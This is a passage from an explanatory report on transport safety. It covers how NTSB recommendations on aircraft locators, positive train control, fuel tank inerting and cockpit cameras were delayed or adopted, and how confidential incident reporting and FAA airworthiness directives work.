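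House leaders had introduced the ALERT Act a few days earlier and presented it as an answer to the 50 recommendations. According to Transport Topics' *NTSB's Homendy* (2026), the bill called for an FAA rule on locator technology instead of requiring ADS-B In directly, and it exempted business jets and small planes in some airspace. Homendy objected to the bill and to its sponsors' description of it. The four board members wrote to the House committees that they could not support it, and the board published a comparison of the bill with the board's recommendations. Sam Graves and Rick Larsen, the transportation committee's leaders, maintained that the bill effectively addressed all 50.

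The dispute narrowed within a month. The House committees accepted technical help from the board and published a revised text on March 24. In its *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026), the board judged that the actions in the new text would address its recommendations once the agencies completed them. The House passed its bill, but Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell, the ROTOR Act's leading supporters, opposed it as too weak.

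In October the Army released its own investigation, which found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management" (Roll Call, *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks*, 2026). Cruz and Cantwell announced an agreement in principle with House leaders on November 17. The agreement covered ADS-B In but left the military provisions under negotiation (Walsh, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, 2026). The FAA had by then stopped air traffic controllers near the airport from relying only on pilots to see and avoid each other (Associated Press, *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*, 2026).

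Within a week of the agreement, the Army was planning to resume helicopter training near the airport. AVweb's *Army Looks to Resume Helicopter Training Near Reagan National* quotes a local congressman who objected that the board's recommendations were not yet fully in place. In December the Army postponed the flights and hoped to resume them in January, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*, though the FAA had not received a formal request. Lawmakers still had not settled the rules for military aircraft. The Senate's bill would give operators until the end of 2031 to install the equipment, 23 years after the board first recommended it.

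## Three recommendations that waited for decades

Besides ADS-B In, the NTSB has had to keep asking for three other safety measures. In 1970 the board asked the rail regulator to look into automatic controls that would stop a train before a collision. Congress later required them by law, and railroads finished installing them at the end of 2020. In 1996 the board recommended changes to keep airliners' fuel tanks from exploding. The FAA acted once its own engineers had built a cheaper device, and it gave airlines until 2017 to refit their planes. Since 2000 the board has wanted cameras in airline cockpits, but the FAA has never required them, and the argument over them is unresolved.

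### Positive train control

On the evening of August 20, 1969, two Penn Central commuter trains collided head-on on a single-track branch line in Darien, Connecticut. According to the NTSB's *Collision of Trains N-48 and N-49 at Darien, Connecticut* (1970), a train carrying 60 to 80 passengers should have pulled into a siding so that an empty train could pass. The dispatcher had sent this instruction as a train order, a written message that an operator hands to the crew. The conductor had also arranged to wave to the engineer if they had to meet another train, but that wave had long meant something else on the railroad. The board thought the engineer had most probably assumed he had the right of way and never read the order. He ran past the siding at nearly 30 miles an hour, and four people died. The crew had closed the front car that evening because they did not need the seats; otherwise,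 the toll would have been far higher.

The line had no automatic signals and nothing that could stop a train that missed its siding. Yet the board only asked the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, to study whether requiring automatic train control was feasible where passenger trains had to meet other trains. The FRA was to do the study only if Congress passed a bill giving it more authority.

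The board's later publicity made its original recommendation, a feasibility study for meeting points, sound larger than it was. NTSB's *Implement Positive Train Control in 2015* (2015) describes it as the "forerunner" of positive train control, and in 2019 the board marked a fiftieth anniversary, which Railway Age's *PTC's 50th Anniversary?* mocked. The board asked for something close to equipping the national network in 1987, when Recommendation R-87-16 called for federal standards requiring a system on main lines that would keep all trains apart. Counted from 1987, the wait was 33 years rather than 50.

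Railroads were already developing similar systems. Burlington Northern worked on one between 1983 and 1992, and the large American and Canadian railroads jointly began another in 1984. Both could keep trains apart and handle business functions. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Benefits and Costs of Positive Train Control* (2004) recounts that Burlington Northern and the industry's trade association stopped supporting the two systems in 1993, with little or no public explanation. That November, a Burlington Northern freight train and a Union Pacific freight train collided head-on near Kelso, Washington, killing all five crew members.

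In a 1994 report to Congress, the FRA put the cost of equipping the national network at between $859 million and about $1.1 billion, against safety savings of $34.5 million a year. Even at the lower figure, the savings would have taken about 25 years to cover the cost. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994), a letter to the head of the FRA, disputed this calculation. It argued that damages from a single serious passenger accident could exceed $34.5 million, and that the FRA had left out savings on fuel, equipment and maintenance. But it also conceded that the systems would "never be economically justified" if safety remained the only benefit identified. The board's case now depended partly on railroads' fuel savings, a subject on which its accident investigations gave it no special authority.

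In 1999, an advisory committee to the FRA again found that the safety benefits did not justify the investment. In 2002, 12 years after the board had put the technology on its Most Wanted List, the Senate Appropriations Committee complained that even lines with heavy passenger traffic remained largely unprotected. Congress told the FRA to redo the analysis and include the savings to railroads and their customers.

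The FRA's contractor estimated that a full system would cost the railroads $2 billion to $3.7 billion to buy and install. It expected companies that ship goods by rail to gain at least $1.55 billion a year from faster and more reliable service, and the public to gain as some freight moved off the highways. The railroads would receive less than 6 percent of the total benefits and might lose money. The railroads disputed many of the contractor's assumptions, and the FRA declined to endorse either side. If the contractor was right, the railroads had little financial reason to install the system, which would help explain the delay.

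Congress took up rail safety again, and held hearings, after an accident at Graniteville, South Carolina, in January 2005. A freight train ran through a wrongly set switch, hit a train on a siding and ruptured a tank car of chlorine. Nine people died, and about 5,400 had to leave the area. According to *Federal Railroad Safety Programs*, a report for Congress (Peterman, 2008), the House passed a rail safety bill in October 2007 and the Senate passed its own on August 1, 2008. Both bills set a deadline for positive train control.

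On September 12, 2008, a commuter train and a freight train collided at Chatsworth, California, killing 25 people and injuring more than 100. Both chambers of Congress had already voted for a train control deadline. The House approved a combined bill 12 days after the collision, and it became law on October 16. Chatsworth probably explains the speed of this last step. It may also have saved the bill, since Congress does not always reconcile two versions before its term ends.

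The law required the equipment by the end of 2015 on lines that carry passengers and on main freight lines that carry poisonous gases. GAO's *Department of Transportation, Federal Railroad Administration* (2010), a short review by the audit office of Congress, reports that the FRA expected the resulting rule to cost $13.2 billion over 20 years and bring $674 million in benefits from avoided accidents, or about $20 spent for every dollar saved. In a longer review in 2013, GAO agreed that costs probably exceeded benefits but had little confidence in the exact figures, partly because some of the data were up to ten years old.

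Ellig and Horney (2016), in *Preventing a Regulatory Train Wreck*, a working paper from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, criticize Congress for hardly looking at these numbers. They found that six congressional hearings after Graniteville touched on the technology's costs or benefits, and that only one FRA witness mentioned the agency's 2004 study. They also report that the FRA, in a side calculation, added possible business and social benefits worth between $6.3 billion and $14.1 billion over 20 years. At the top of that range, the system would have paid for itself. But the calculation assumed a system that could replace the existing signals and run the railroad. Almost all the railroads chose a simpler one that works on top of the existing signals, and GAO did not expect it to produce business benefits on its own. The FRA could not act on any of these estimates, because Congress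 had left the agency almost no choice.

Most railroads missed the 2015 deadline. They had to equip about 18,000 locomotives, install 38,000 trackside units and replace 12,000 signals, and many of the components did not exist when Congress passed the law. By the end of 2012 they had fully equipped less than 1 percent of the locomotives. The FRA had 11 people to review safety plans from 37 railroads, each likely to be hundreds of pages long. In 2013 the federal communications regulator also asked railroads to stop putting up some of the radio towers while it worked out how to review them. Congress then gave railroads until 2018 to install the hardware and until the end of 2020 to have everything working.

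In the meantime, an Amtrak train crashed south of Seattle in December 2017, killing three people, on a new route that did not yet have positive train control. Two months later, another Amtrak train ran through a misaligned switch at Cayce, South Carolina, and hit a freight train, killing two crew members. The signals there were off so that workers could install the system.

The railroads met the 2020 deadline, and the board announced that it would close three recommendations as acceptable (NTSB, 2021). It had issued one of them to the freight railroad CSX after a collision near Silver Spring, Maryland, killed 11 people in February 1996. The board counted 154 accidents between the Darien collision and 2019 that the system would have prevented. Those accidents killed 305 people and injured 6,883.

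These figures, often read as the death toll of the delay, include deaths from the 1970s, when nobody had a system ready for the whole network, and leave out collisions that the board did not investigate. According to the railroad magazine Trains (2021), there were 244 mainline collisions in 1975. The annual number fell to 77 in 1995 and 19 in 2015, well before the railroads had finished installing positive train control. Ron Batory, then head of the FRA, gave much of the credit to better training and certification of engineers, stricter operations and the end of train orders. The Darien collision began with a train order, so ending train orders removed one of its causes without new equipment on locomotives. Positive train control still prevents accidents that training and operating rules do not, such as those at Chatsworth and Cayce, but nobody knows how many of the 305 lives earlier adoption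 would have saved.

### Fuel tank inerting

TWA flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded over the Atlantic on July 17, 1996, soon after leaving New York, killing all 230 people on board. The FBI at first suspected a bomb, and for a time it was unclear which agency was in charge, according to 6abc's *US unveils new rule on airplane fuel tanks*. The NTSB eventually found that the mixture of fuel vapor and air in the center wing tank had ignited.

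In Recommendation A-96-174, numbered for the year of the accident, the board asked the FAA to stop large airplanes from flying with explosive mixtures in their tanks. AviationPros' *NTSB Chairman Commends FAA on Major Advancement In Aviation Safety* reports that the board wanted the FAA to seriously consider inerting, which means replacing oxygen in the tank with nitrogen. It wanted the change on new designs and, where feasible, on existing airplanes.

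Fuel vapor needs oxygen to ignite. AIN's *New fuel tank rules will make everyone safer* (2008), a column in an aviation trade paper, puts the dangerous range at about 12 to 20 percent oxygen, so adding enough nitrogen will keep the vapor from burning. The alternative is to remove every possible source of a spark. The FAA worked toward this by issuing about 100 airworthiness directives, which are binding orders to inspect, repair or change a type of aircraft. Some dealt with badly made fuel pumps and chafed wires. But a directive can only remove a spark source that somebody has identified, while nitrogen also protects against the ones nobody has found.

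Inerting looked too expensive at first. A working group advising the FAA on new rules studied several ways to make tanks less flammable. The FAA initially estimated that future explosions would cost $2 billion over ten years if the fleet stayed unchanged, and the techniques the group studied would have cost more. The group thought filling tanks with nitrogen on the ground before takeoff needed further study, and it considered some other ideas too immature to use.

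In May 2002, FAA engineers unveiled a working prototype of a system that cuts the oxygen in a fuel tank by almost half. Compressed air from the engines passes through a membrane that separates the nitrogen from the oxygen, according to AVweb's *A Decade Later, FAA Moves On Exploding Fuel Tanks*. The system then pumps the nitrogen into the tank and releases the oxygen into the atmosphere. The equipment weighed less than 200 pounds, cost between $140,000 and $220,000 per airplane, and needed about $14,000 of maintenance a year. Robert Sturgell, the FAA's acting head in 2008, said people had claimed early on that it "could not be done", according to AVweb's *FAA Mandates Fuel-Tank Changes For Airlines*.

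Boeing developed its own version, which regulators certified in 2005. The same year, the FAA proposed a rule that would have made airlines refit more than 3,200 airplanes. Aerospace News gave a preliminary cost of about $808 million for the American fleet. The industry still objected to the price. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, Boeing asked the FAA to exempt older airplanes that were within about five years of retirement.

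The FAA published *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008) four days after the twelfth anniversary of the TWA accident. The rule set a safety requirement without specifying which inerting technology companies had to use. Claims Journal's *New Air Safety Rule Aims to Prevent Airplane Fuel Tank Explosions* (2008) reports that airlines had nine years to refit 2,730 Airbus and Boeing passenger planes built since 1991. FlightGlobal reports that manufacturers had two years to determine which aircraft needed the change, and airlines had another seven to make it. The refits would cost $435 million over 35 years, and the whole rule about $1 billion. By then, TWA 800 and three other tank explosions since 1989 had killed 346 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA issues new fuel tank rules*.

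These figures are not directly comparable with the working group's, which covered different techniques and a shorter period. Still, a refit at $435 million was much easier to defend than an option costing more than $2 billion. The airlines' trade association said publicly only that its members would, of course, comply.

Nitrogen systems also need maintenance for as long as the airplane flies. The FAA's *Operator Information for Incorporating Fuel Tank Flammability Reduction Requirements* (2012) gives guidance on how airlines should include the new requirements in their maintenance and inspection programs. An airline that installed the system in 2010 and later neglected it would have lost the lesson, as ICI did with slip-plates.

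### Cockpit image recorders

An airliner's flight data recorder and cockpit voice recorder do not show what the pilots are doing. EgyptAir flight 990 crashed in 1999, killing all 217 people on board, and the NTSB concluded that the first officer had crashed it intentionally. In 2000 Jim Hall, then the board's chairman, urged the FAA to require image recorders on commercial airliners, according to The Star's *Air India crash rekindles debate over cockpit video recorders* (2025). Hall also chaired the board in 1994, when it wrote to the FRA about the benefits of train control.

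According to the NTSB's *Install Crash Resistant Recorders*, the FAA has not required the recorders because of privacy, security, cost and other concerns. Pilots' unions have also resisted them. Anthony Brickhouse, an aviation safety expert who favors cameras, accepts that commercial pilots have real concerns.

One concern is that cockpit video could become public. Federal law already bars the NTSB from releasing it, as it does voice recordings, but the ban doesn't apply to the foreign investigators who usually hold the recorders when an airliner crashes abroad. Video of a crew's last moments would also be far more tempting to leak than a transcript.

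Pilots may also worry about how their employers would use the recordings. The board argues that charter and air tour companies could prevent accidents by regularly using data, audio and video recordings to evaluate crews. For airliners, the board says it wants video to help investigators determine what a crew did before a crash. An airline pilot could still reasonably fear that his company would later use the camera to watch him at work every day. John Nance, a former airline pilot who works on air safety, told reporters that safety "unequivocally" outweighs privacy. His argument is stronger for recordings that only accident investigators can see than for recordings that an airline reviews every week.

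Cameras are also harder to justify financially than the other two devices. Positive train control stops a train and nitrogen stops a fire, so an economist can at least estimate how many accidents they will prevent. Unless operators also use it for routine monitoring, a camera helps only after a crash, by making the explanation more certain, and the value of that certainty depends on what people do with it. The board has since cited crashes in Texas, Indonesia and Ethiopia in which it thinks video would have been extremely helpful.

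The crash of Air India flight 171 on June 12, 2025, revived the argument over cockpit cameras. The London-bound Boeing 787 went down just after takeoff from Ahmedabad. The Independent's *Should commercial airliners be equipped with cockpit video cameras* (2025) reports that 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground died, and that investigators had to consider whether a pilot had cut off the fuel seconds after takeoff. In the voice recording, one pilot asks the other about cutting off the fuel, and the other denies doing so. Video of the fuel switches might have shown whether a pilot moved them, and which one.

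Willie Walsh, head of the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' global trade body, said it was "quite possible" that video would significantly help investigators, according to Mexico Business News' *IATA Backs Cockpit Cameras After Air India Crash Report*. His support matters because airlines would have to buy the equipment. An Indian pilots' association denounced what it called reckless insinuations of pilot suicide and asked for restraint while the investigation continued. The Air Current, an aviation news service, thought the accident could finally persuade lawmakers and regulators, but expected opposition.

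As of July 2026, the FAA had still not mandated the cameras, according to the board's website. The 25-hour voice recorders that Congress ordered in 2024 will preserve more sound but no pictures. They would not help much with a case like Air India, where investigators have the words but still need to know what the pilots did.

### What ended each delay

| | Positive train control | Fuel tank inerting | Cockpit image recorders |
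|---|---|---|---|
| Accident that led to the first recommendation | Darien, 1969 (4 deaths) | TWA 800, 1996 (230 deaths) | EgyptAir 990, 1999 (217 deaths) |
| First recommendation | 1970 for a study, 1987 for a federal requirement | 1996 | 2000 |
| Main objections | Cost far above the safety benefits | Cost and immature technology | Privacy, security and cost |
| What ended the delay | A law in 2008 | The FAA's prototype of 2002, then a rule in 2008 | Nothing by July 2026 |
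| Years from recommendation to binding requirement | 38, or 21 from 1987 | 12 | None after 26 years |
| Years from recommendation to completion or deadline | 50, or 33 from 1987 | 21 | None set |

The fuel tank case moved fastest, probably because engineers could remove the objection. A cheaper train control system would have helped the railroads less, since the FRA's estimates of cost were many times its estimates of safety benefits, and the railroads needed an order from Congress. Cheaper cameras would probably not persuade the pilots, who object to what might happen to the pictures. Firm limits on what airlines and foreign investigators may do with the pictures seem more likely to end the dispute than a change in the equipment.

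It is harder to tell whether the board's recommendations sped up adoption or only showed afterward that someone had given a warning. *The result of 50 years of NTSB investigations and advocacy*, a case study from Harvard's Belfer Center, credits the board with noticing the pattern in railroad accidents and campaigning for the remedy. The best evidence for this view predates the Chatsworth collision. In 2002 senators cited the Most Wanted List when they complained about slow progress, and by August 2008 both chambers had voted for a deadline. When the collision killed 25 people that September, Congress already had a bill with a specific remedy, so it did not have to start by asking what might have prevented the crash.

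But the board's letters never persuaded the FRA, whose studies reached the same conclusion about safety benefits in 1994, 1999 and 2009. Ellig and Horney point out that the board did not produce a comprehensive estimate of the deaths and damage the technology would prevent, or study why railroads were so slow to adopt it. Its case rested on a growing list of accidents. That may have suited Congress, which could act on such a list, whereas the FRA had to compare costs and benefits.

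The record's effect on fuel tanks is harder to separate from the effect of the accident, because the board made its recommendation within months of the explosion. The FAA's engineers might have looked for a cheap source of nitrogen after 230 deaths even if nobody had asked them to. But the recommendation kept inerting under consideration after the working group found its options too expensive. The board also put inerting on its Most Wanted List and welcomed the final rule as a response to recommendation A-96-174.

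Twenty-six years of requests for cockpit cameras have produced no requirement to install them, so repetition is clearly not enough when the people who would have to accept a change strongly oppose it. The earlier requests may still have made the debate start sooner, since journalists and airline executives were discussing a specific proposal within weeks of the Air India crash.

These three recommendations are well known for having taken so long, so they don't show how recommendations usually fare. Others, such as those to De Havilland Canada after the Mutiny Bay crash, take only a few years and attract far less attention.

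## Confidential reports of events that were not accidents

TWA flight 514, a Boeing 727 bound for Washington's Dulles airport, flew into a mountain in Virginia on December 1, 1974, killing all 92 people aboard. According to NTSB's *Trans World Airlines, Inc., Boeing 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), the probable cause was the crew's decision to descend to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that minimum altitude applied. FAA's *Boeing 727-231* recounts that the controller cleared the crew for the approach when they reported reaching 7,000 feet. They misunderstood the clearance and descended too early, about 25 nautical miles from the airport.

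About six weeks before, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same clearance at the same place and narrowly missed the mountaintop. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* identifies the airline as United. According to a passage of the board's report reprinted in *1974 — Dec 1, TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA*, the company had an anonymous safety program, learned of the descent and warned its own pilots. Unlike ICI, which had forgotten its lesson about slip-plates, United acted on what it learned within weeks. But there was no system for passing such details to other airlines, so the TWA crew had no way of hearing about it.

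### A neutral agency to receive the reports

The FAA set up a voluntary reporting program on April 30, 1975, but the agency was a poor choice to receive the reports because it also punishes pilots who break its rules. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA's admission that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the program. In August 1975 the FAA agreed that NASA, which does aviation research but has no power over pilots' certificates, would receive and analyze the reports instead.

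The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on April 15, 1976. NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026), the fiftieth-anniversary issue of the system's newsletter, lists its founding principles as voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent. The FAA pays for the system and gives people an incentive to use it, while NASA keeps their names from the FAA.

### What happens to one report

A pilot who levels off at the wrong altitude can report it to NASA on a paper or online form. The form has a strip at the top for the pilot's name and address. NASA stamps the strip with the date and time and sends it back as a receipt.

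The receipt matters if the FAA learns of the mistake from someone else, such as a controller. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that the agency may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
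- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew or should have known about it.

The FAA also may not use the report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. NASA forwards reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names attached. The waiver of penalties does not apply to air traffic controllers, who have a separate program.

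Two analysts read each report within five working days. If a report describes a hazard, NASA can send an alert without names to an organization that could fix the problem. In 2023, for example, an alert led the FAA to confirm that two charts disagreed about the direction of a holding pattern at a navigation beacon. The agency planned to correct them by October. By the end of 2023 NASA had sent 7,436 alerts, about one for every 280 reports.

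The analysts choose some reports for fuller study. They may telephone the reporter to clarify a point, and they combine reports of the same event into one record. They then remove anything that could identify the people involved, code the record by subject and enter it in a public database that goes back to 1988. NASA returns the identification strip to the reporter and destroys the original report. This protects the reporter, but it also prevents researchers from asking the reporter questions later.

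### Volume and cost

ASRS received about 400 reports a month when it began and 106,087 in all of 2023. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing to renew the government's approval for collecting the reports, estimated that the program would receive about 126,000 a year, with airlines forwarding about 107,000 of them, or 85 percent, from their own reporting programs. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports, including 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots and only 266 from controllers. It issued 36 alerts that month.

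The contract for processing the reports costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report, and almost all of it goes to labor. That pays for an expert to read a report and perhaps make a phone call, but not to investigate. The analysts include retired controllers, mechanics, and active and retired pilots, with more than 600 years of aviation experience between them.

### Airline programs and pooled data

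Many airlines run an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which collects reports from their employees. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report on the January 2025 collision near Reagan National, describes how these programs work. A committee from the airline's management, the union and the FAA reviews each report and rejects those that involve gross negligence, crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsehood. Nobody may use an accepted report to discipline the employee, and federal rules keep it from the public. The committee can also ask for corrective action, which NASA's analysts cannot do. Controllers have an equivalent, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP), and the FAA shares reports with airlines so that reviewers can compare the pilot's account with the controller's.

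Airlines also monitor data from their flight recorders, as the NTSB wants charter operators to do. Each airline can see its own data, and the FAA's Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS) pools them and employees' reports with radar records from more than 120 million flights. MITRE, a contractor, removes identifying details and gives participants combined figures. The program grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines.

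The public cannot see the data that companies contribute, and accident investigators have only limited access. Under a 2012 agreement, the NTSB may ask ASIAS only about specific airline accidents. The program's executive board must approve each request and the publication of any information it provides. Airlines would probably share less without these limits, but they also prevent the NTSB from searching the data for a developing danger before an accident happens.

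Other countries copied the ASRS model. Britain's Confidential Human Incident Reporting Program (CHIRP) dates from 1982, and Canada followed in 1985 and Brazil in 1997. NASA also runs a version for American railroads. It was expected to receive about 4,000 reports in 2025, compared with 126,000 for aviation.

### What the reports can show

Reports are useful for explaining how a mistake happened. Radar can record that an airplane left its assigned altitude, but only the crew can explain that they misheard a number or were busy with a checklist. NASA says ASRS contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars unnecessary conversation among the crew during critical parts of a flight, and helped give rise to collision-warning equipment. NASA is judging its own program here, and it concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented.

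The number of reports depends on more than how dangerous flying is and how much people trust the system. One event may be reported by several people or by nobody. The waiver also gives a pilot who knows he broke a rule a strong reason to file within 10 days, but gives no such reason to one who merely noticed something odd. Trends are hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a program for charter operators, received 2,079 reports of 1,458 events in 2025, fewer than the year before. In its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, the foundation took the fall as an encouraging sign of safer flying, but planned to check whether its members were simply tired of reporting.

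Most reports also cannot be verified. In April 2024 an airline pilot told ASRS that a collision warning had sounded on the way into Reagan National, apparently because of a helicopter about 300 feet below. The pilot never saw the helicopter, and the controllers had not mentioned it. The pilot recommended better separation between airplanes on that approach and helicopters flying along the river. The report was in the public database, and nine months later an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over the same river, though on the approach to a different runway.

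### Close encounters near Washington National

The NTSB searched six reporting programs for earlier close calls near the airport.

| Program | Who reports | Who can see the reports | Close calls between airplanes and helicopters near the airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP | Pilots and other airline staff | The airline, its review committee and ASIAS | 85 from February 2020 to October 2024 |
| ATSAP | Controllers | The FAA's air traffic organization and ASIAS | 26 from January 2011 to August 2023 |
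| Mandatory occurrence reports | Controllers | The FAA's air traffic organization and ASIAS, and the NTSB on request | 90 from March 2013 to March 2024 |
| ASRS | Anyone in aviation | The public | 33 from 1988 to 2024 |
| FAA near-midair database | Pilots and controllers | The public until 2021, then the FAA | 30 from 1987 to March 2021, including events without helicopters |
| Army safety system | Army personnel | The Army | None from October 2019 to February 2025 |

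These reports were hard to find. Airline employees filed 16,116 ASAP reports about the airport in the period shown, and only one in 190 described a close call with a helicopter. Among the controllers' mandatory reports, about one in 1,900 did. Someone who already suspected a problem with helicopters could have searched for them, but someone reading the reports in order would probably not have noticed a pattern. The FAA also stopped adding to its public near-midair database in 2021 because of a software change, so outsiders lost one source of information about close calls.

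Radar recorded far more close encounters. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, or about 390 times a month. In 85 of these cases, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. FlightGlobal reported in March 2025 that Homendy said the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA could have used at any time. But the final report traces the counts to radar, so they did not depend on people choosing to report.

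The larger figure overstates the number of near misses. Controllers near the airport often let helicopter pilots who could see an airplane keep a safe distance by eye, and the radar data do not show when controllers had done this. The 85 closest encounters, about two a month, are stronger evidence of danger, and all of them involved an arriving airplane.

One common measure of collision risk made Reagan National look safer than average. Airliners carry a system that orders the crew to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Between February 2020 and February 2025, there were 13.9 such orders for every 10,000 flights near the airport, compared with 21.7 nationally. But the system does not give these orders below 900 feet, and the helicopters near the runways flew much lower than that. It gives milder traffic warnings at lower altitudes, but for about half of the airliners using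 the airport, the data that ASIAS received did not include them. ASIAS had noticed some risk near two bridges farther from the runways, where the airplanes were still high enough to receive the orders.

### Why nobody acted

According to the NTSB, the FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter. It had two systems that could measure the distance between aircraft but did not routinely combine their results to look for patterns. Washington Examiner's *NTSB* reports that Jana Price, who led the board's work on safety data, told its public meeting in January 2026 that the FAA had mostly reviewed events one at a time to see whether anyone had broken a rule, and that "the pattern was missed." Looking for violations is a poor way to find this kind of danger, because a helicopter can pass close to an airplane without anyone breaking a rule.

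In 2022 the FAA began a review process meant to find patterns across many events, but stopped it after three months to revise the method. When the NTSB finished its report, the FAA was using the revised version only in limited areas and had no date for introducing it nationally.

The other organizations had even less information. PSA Airlines, which operated the airliner, required pilots to report orders to climb or descend but not the milder warnings. It had marked Reagan National as a complex airport mainly because of incidents on the ground. The pilots' and controllers' unions helped review reports, and neither had identified a higher risk of collision there.

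The Army had no program for monitoring how its helicopter crews flew, although Department of Defense policy required one. An Army official testified that the department had declined to fund it. In a 13-month sample, about half of the helicopter flights (260 of 523) exceeded the altitude limit at least once on the stretch of route where the collision later happened. Price (2026) notes in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that helicopter operators also did not learn when their aircraft had set off an airliner's collision warning. The Army's file was therefore empty more because it lacked information than because its crews flew safely.

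Some people in the control tower did know about the problem, and a working group there had proposed changes to the helicopter route that the FAA did not adopt. A former member of the tower's staff told investigators that aircraft often came too close together, that most such events went unreported, and that managers discouraged reports because they made the facility "look bad". She said she faced retaliation after raising her concerns. A reporting program's promise not to punish people may not help much if their own managers punish them for speaking up.

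The probable cause in the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* includes the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach and its failure to regularly review routes and available data. The report lists the lack of effective data sharing among the FAA, aircraft operators and others as a contributing factor.

The danger could also be seen without these data. A helicopter flying at the maximum permitted altitude of 200 feet over the river's eastern shore would have been only about 75 feet below an airplane on the normal descent to runway 33. The FAA's rules called for a review of helicopter routes every year, but Homendy said the board could find no evidence of these reviews, Gizmodo reports. A routine check of the charts might have found the problem before the first close call. The board recommended that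 the FAA define a close encounter and publish a database of them, which would let people outside the agency look for other routes with the same danger.

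## Airworthiness directives as lessons with legal force

A company may ignore an NTSB recommendation or an ASRS alert, but an operator that ignores an airworthiness directive, which is an FAA order, breaks federal law every time the aircraft flies. In November 2025 the FAA used a directive to ground every MD-11, four days after an engine came off a UPS freighter taking off from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed 15 people. Boeing had received its first report of a broken bearing in an MD-11 engine mount in 2002, but it had dealt with the problem through letters of advice that UPS did not have to follow.

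### How a defect becomes a legal order

Airlines must report certain defects to the FAA, as must the holder of the type certificate (the FAA's approval of a design), usually the manufacturer. A defect on one airplane can be enough to start the process that leads to an airworthiness directive. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2026) requires operators of certain Boeing 767s to repeatedly inspect the plate under the satellite antenna, after a maintenance check found corrosion on one airplane's plate.

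The manufacturer usually works out the remedy and sends operators a service bulletin explaining how to inspect or repair the part, or an alert service bulletin if the problem may be critical. Manufacturers typically use service letters for informational updates, according to Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026). Operators can generally choose whether to follow these documents until the FAA cites one in a directive, which makes its instructions compulsory.

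Before issuing a directive, the FAA must find that an unsafe condition exists and is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design. It then normally publishes a proposal and invites comments. For example, the FAA (2026) proposed that airlines replace a batch of compressor blades in some Rolls-Royce Trent engines because a repair had departed from the approved design and made the blades more likely to crack. Comments let other experts test the agency's reasoning. When the FAA (2026) proposed repeated inspections of some 767s, it applied a factor of 0.10 to the intervals for freighters that Israel Aerospace Industries had converted. Israel's aviation regulator could not tell where the factor came from and thought operators would find it very hard to meet.

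Each directive sets a deadline, which may be a date or a number of flight hours or flight cycles (a cycle is one takeoff and landing). Sometimes the hours or cycles are counted for the part instead of the airplane. A commenter on another FAA directive pointed out that the deadline for inspecting certain 767 fittings depended on each fitting's own hours or cycles, so replacing a fitting restarted the count. An operator that prefers a different repair can ask the FAA to approve it as an alternative method of compliance but, unlike the recipient of an NTSB recommendation, needs that approval before using the alternative.

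The FAA numbers directives in sequence as amendments to its regulations. The first MD-11 grounding order, published on November 14, 2025, was amendment 39-23193, and the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Helicopters* (2026), from the following April, was 39-23309. If every directive takes one number, the FAA adopted 116 in those five months, a rate of about 280 a year.

### The order that grounded the MD-11

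The FAA sent MD-11 owners an emergency directive on November 8, 2025. Six days later it issued a replacement that also covered the older DC-10 and MD-10, because their engine mounts are similar. The main paragraphs below are from FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025).

| Paragraph | Content | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Effective date | The day an owner received it, or December 1 for anyone the FAA had not reached | Owners could not keep flying until the official journal came out |
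| Applicability | All MD-11s and the listed MD-10 and DC-10 models, "certificated in any category" | The order follows the design, whoever owns the airplane and whatever it carries |
| Unsafe condition | The left engine and its pylon (the structure that holds it to the wing) came off during takeoff, and the cause was still under investigation | The FAA could act before anyone knew why the accident happened |
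| Inspection and other actions | No further flight until the owner inspects the airplane and corrects any faults by a method that a named FAA office approves | The airplanes stayed on the ground until there was an approved method |
| Special flight permits | None without the FAA's approval | An owner could not simply fly an empty airplane to a repair base |
| Alternative methods | The same FAA office may approve them, and Boeing staff with delegated authority may approve certain repairs | The manufacturer makes some of the regulator's decisions |

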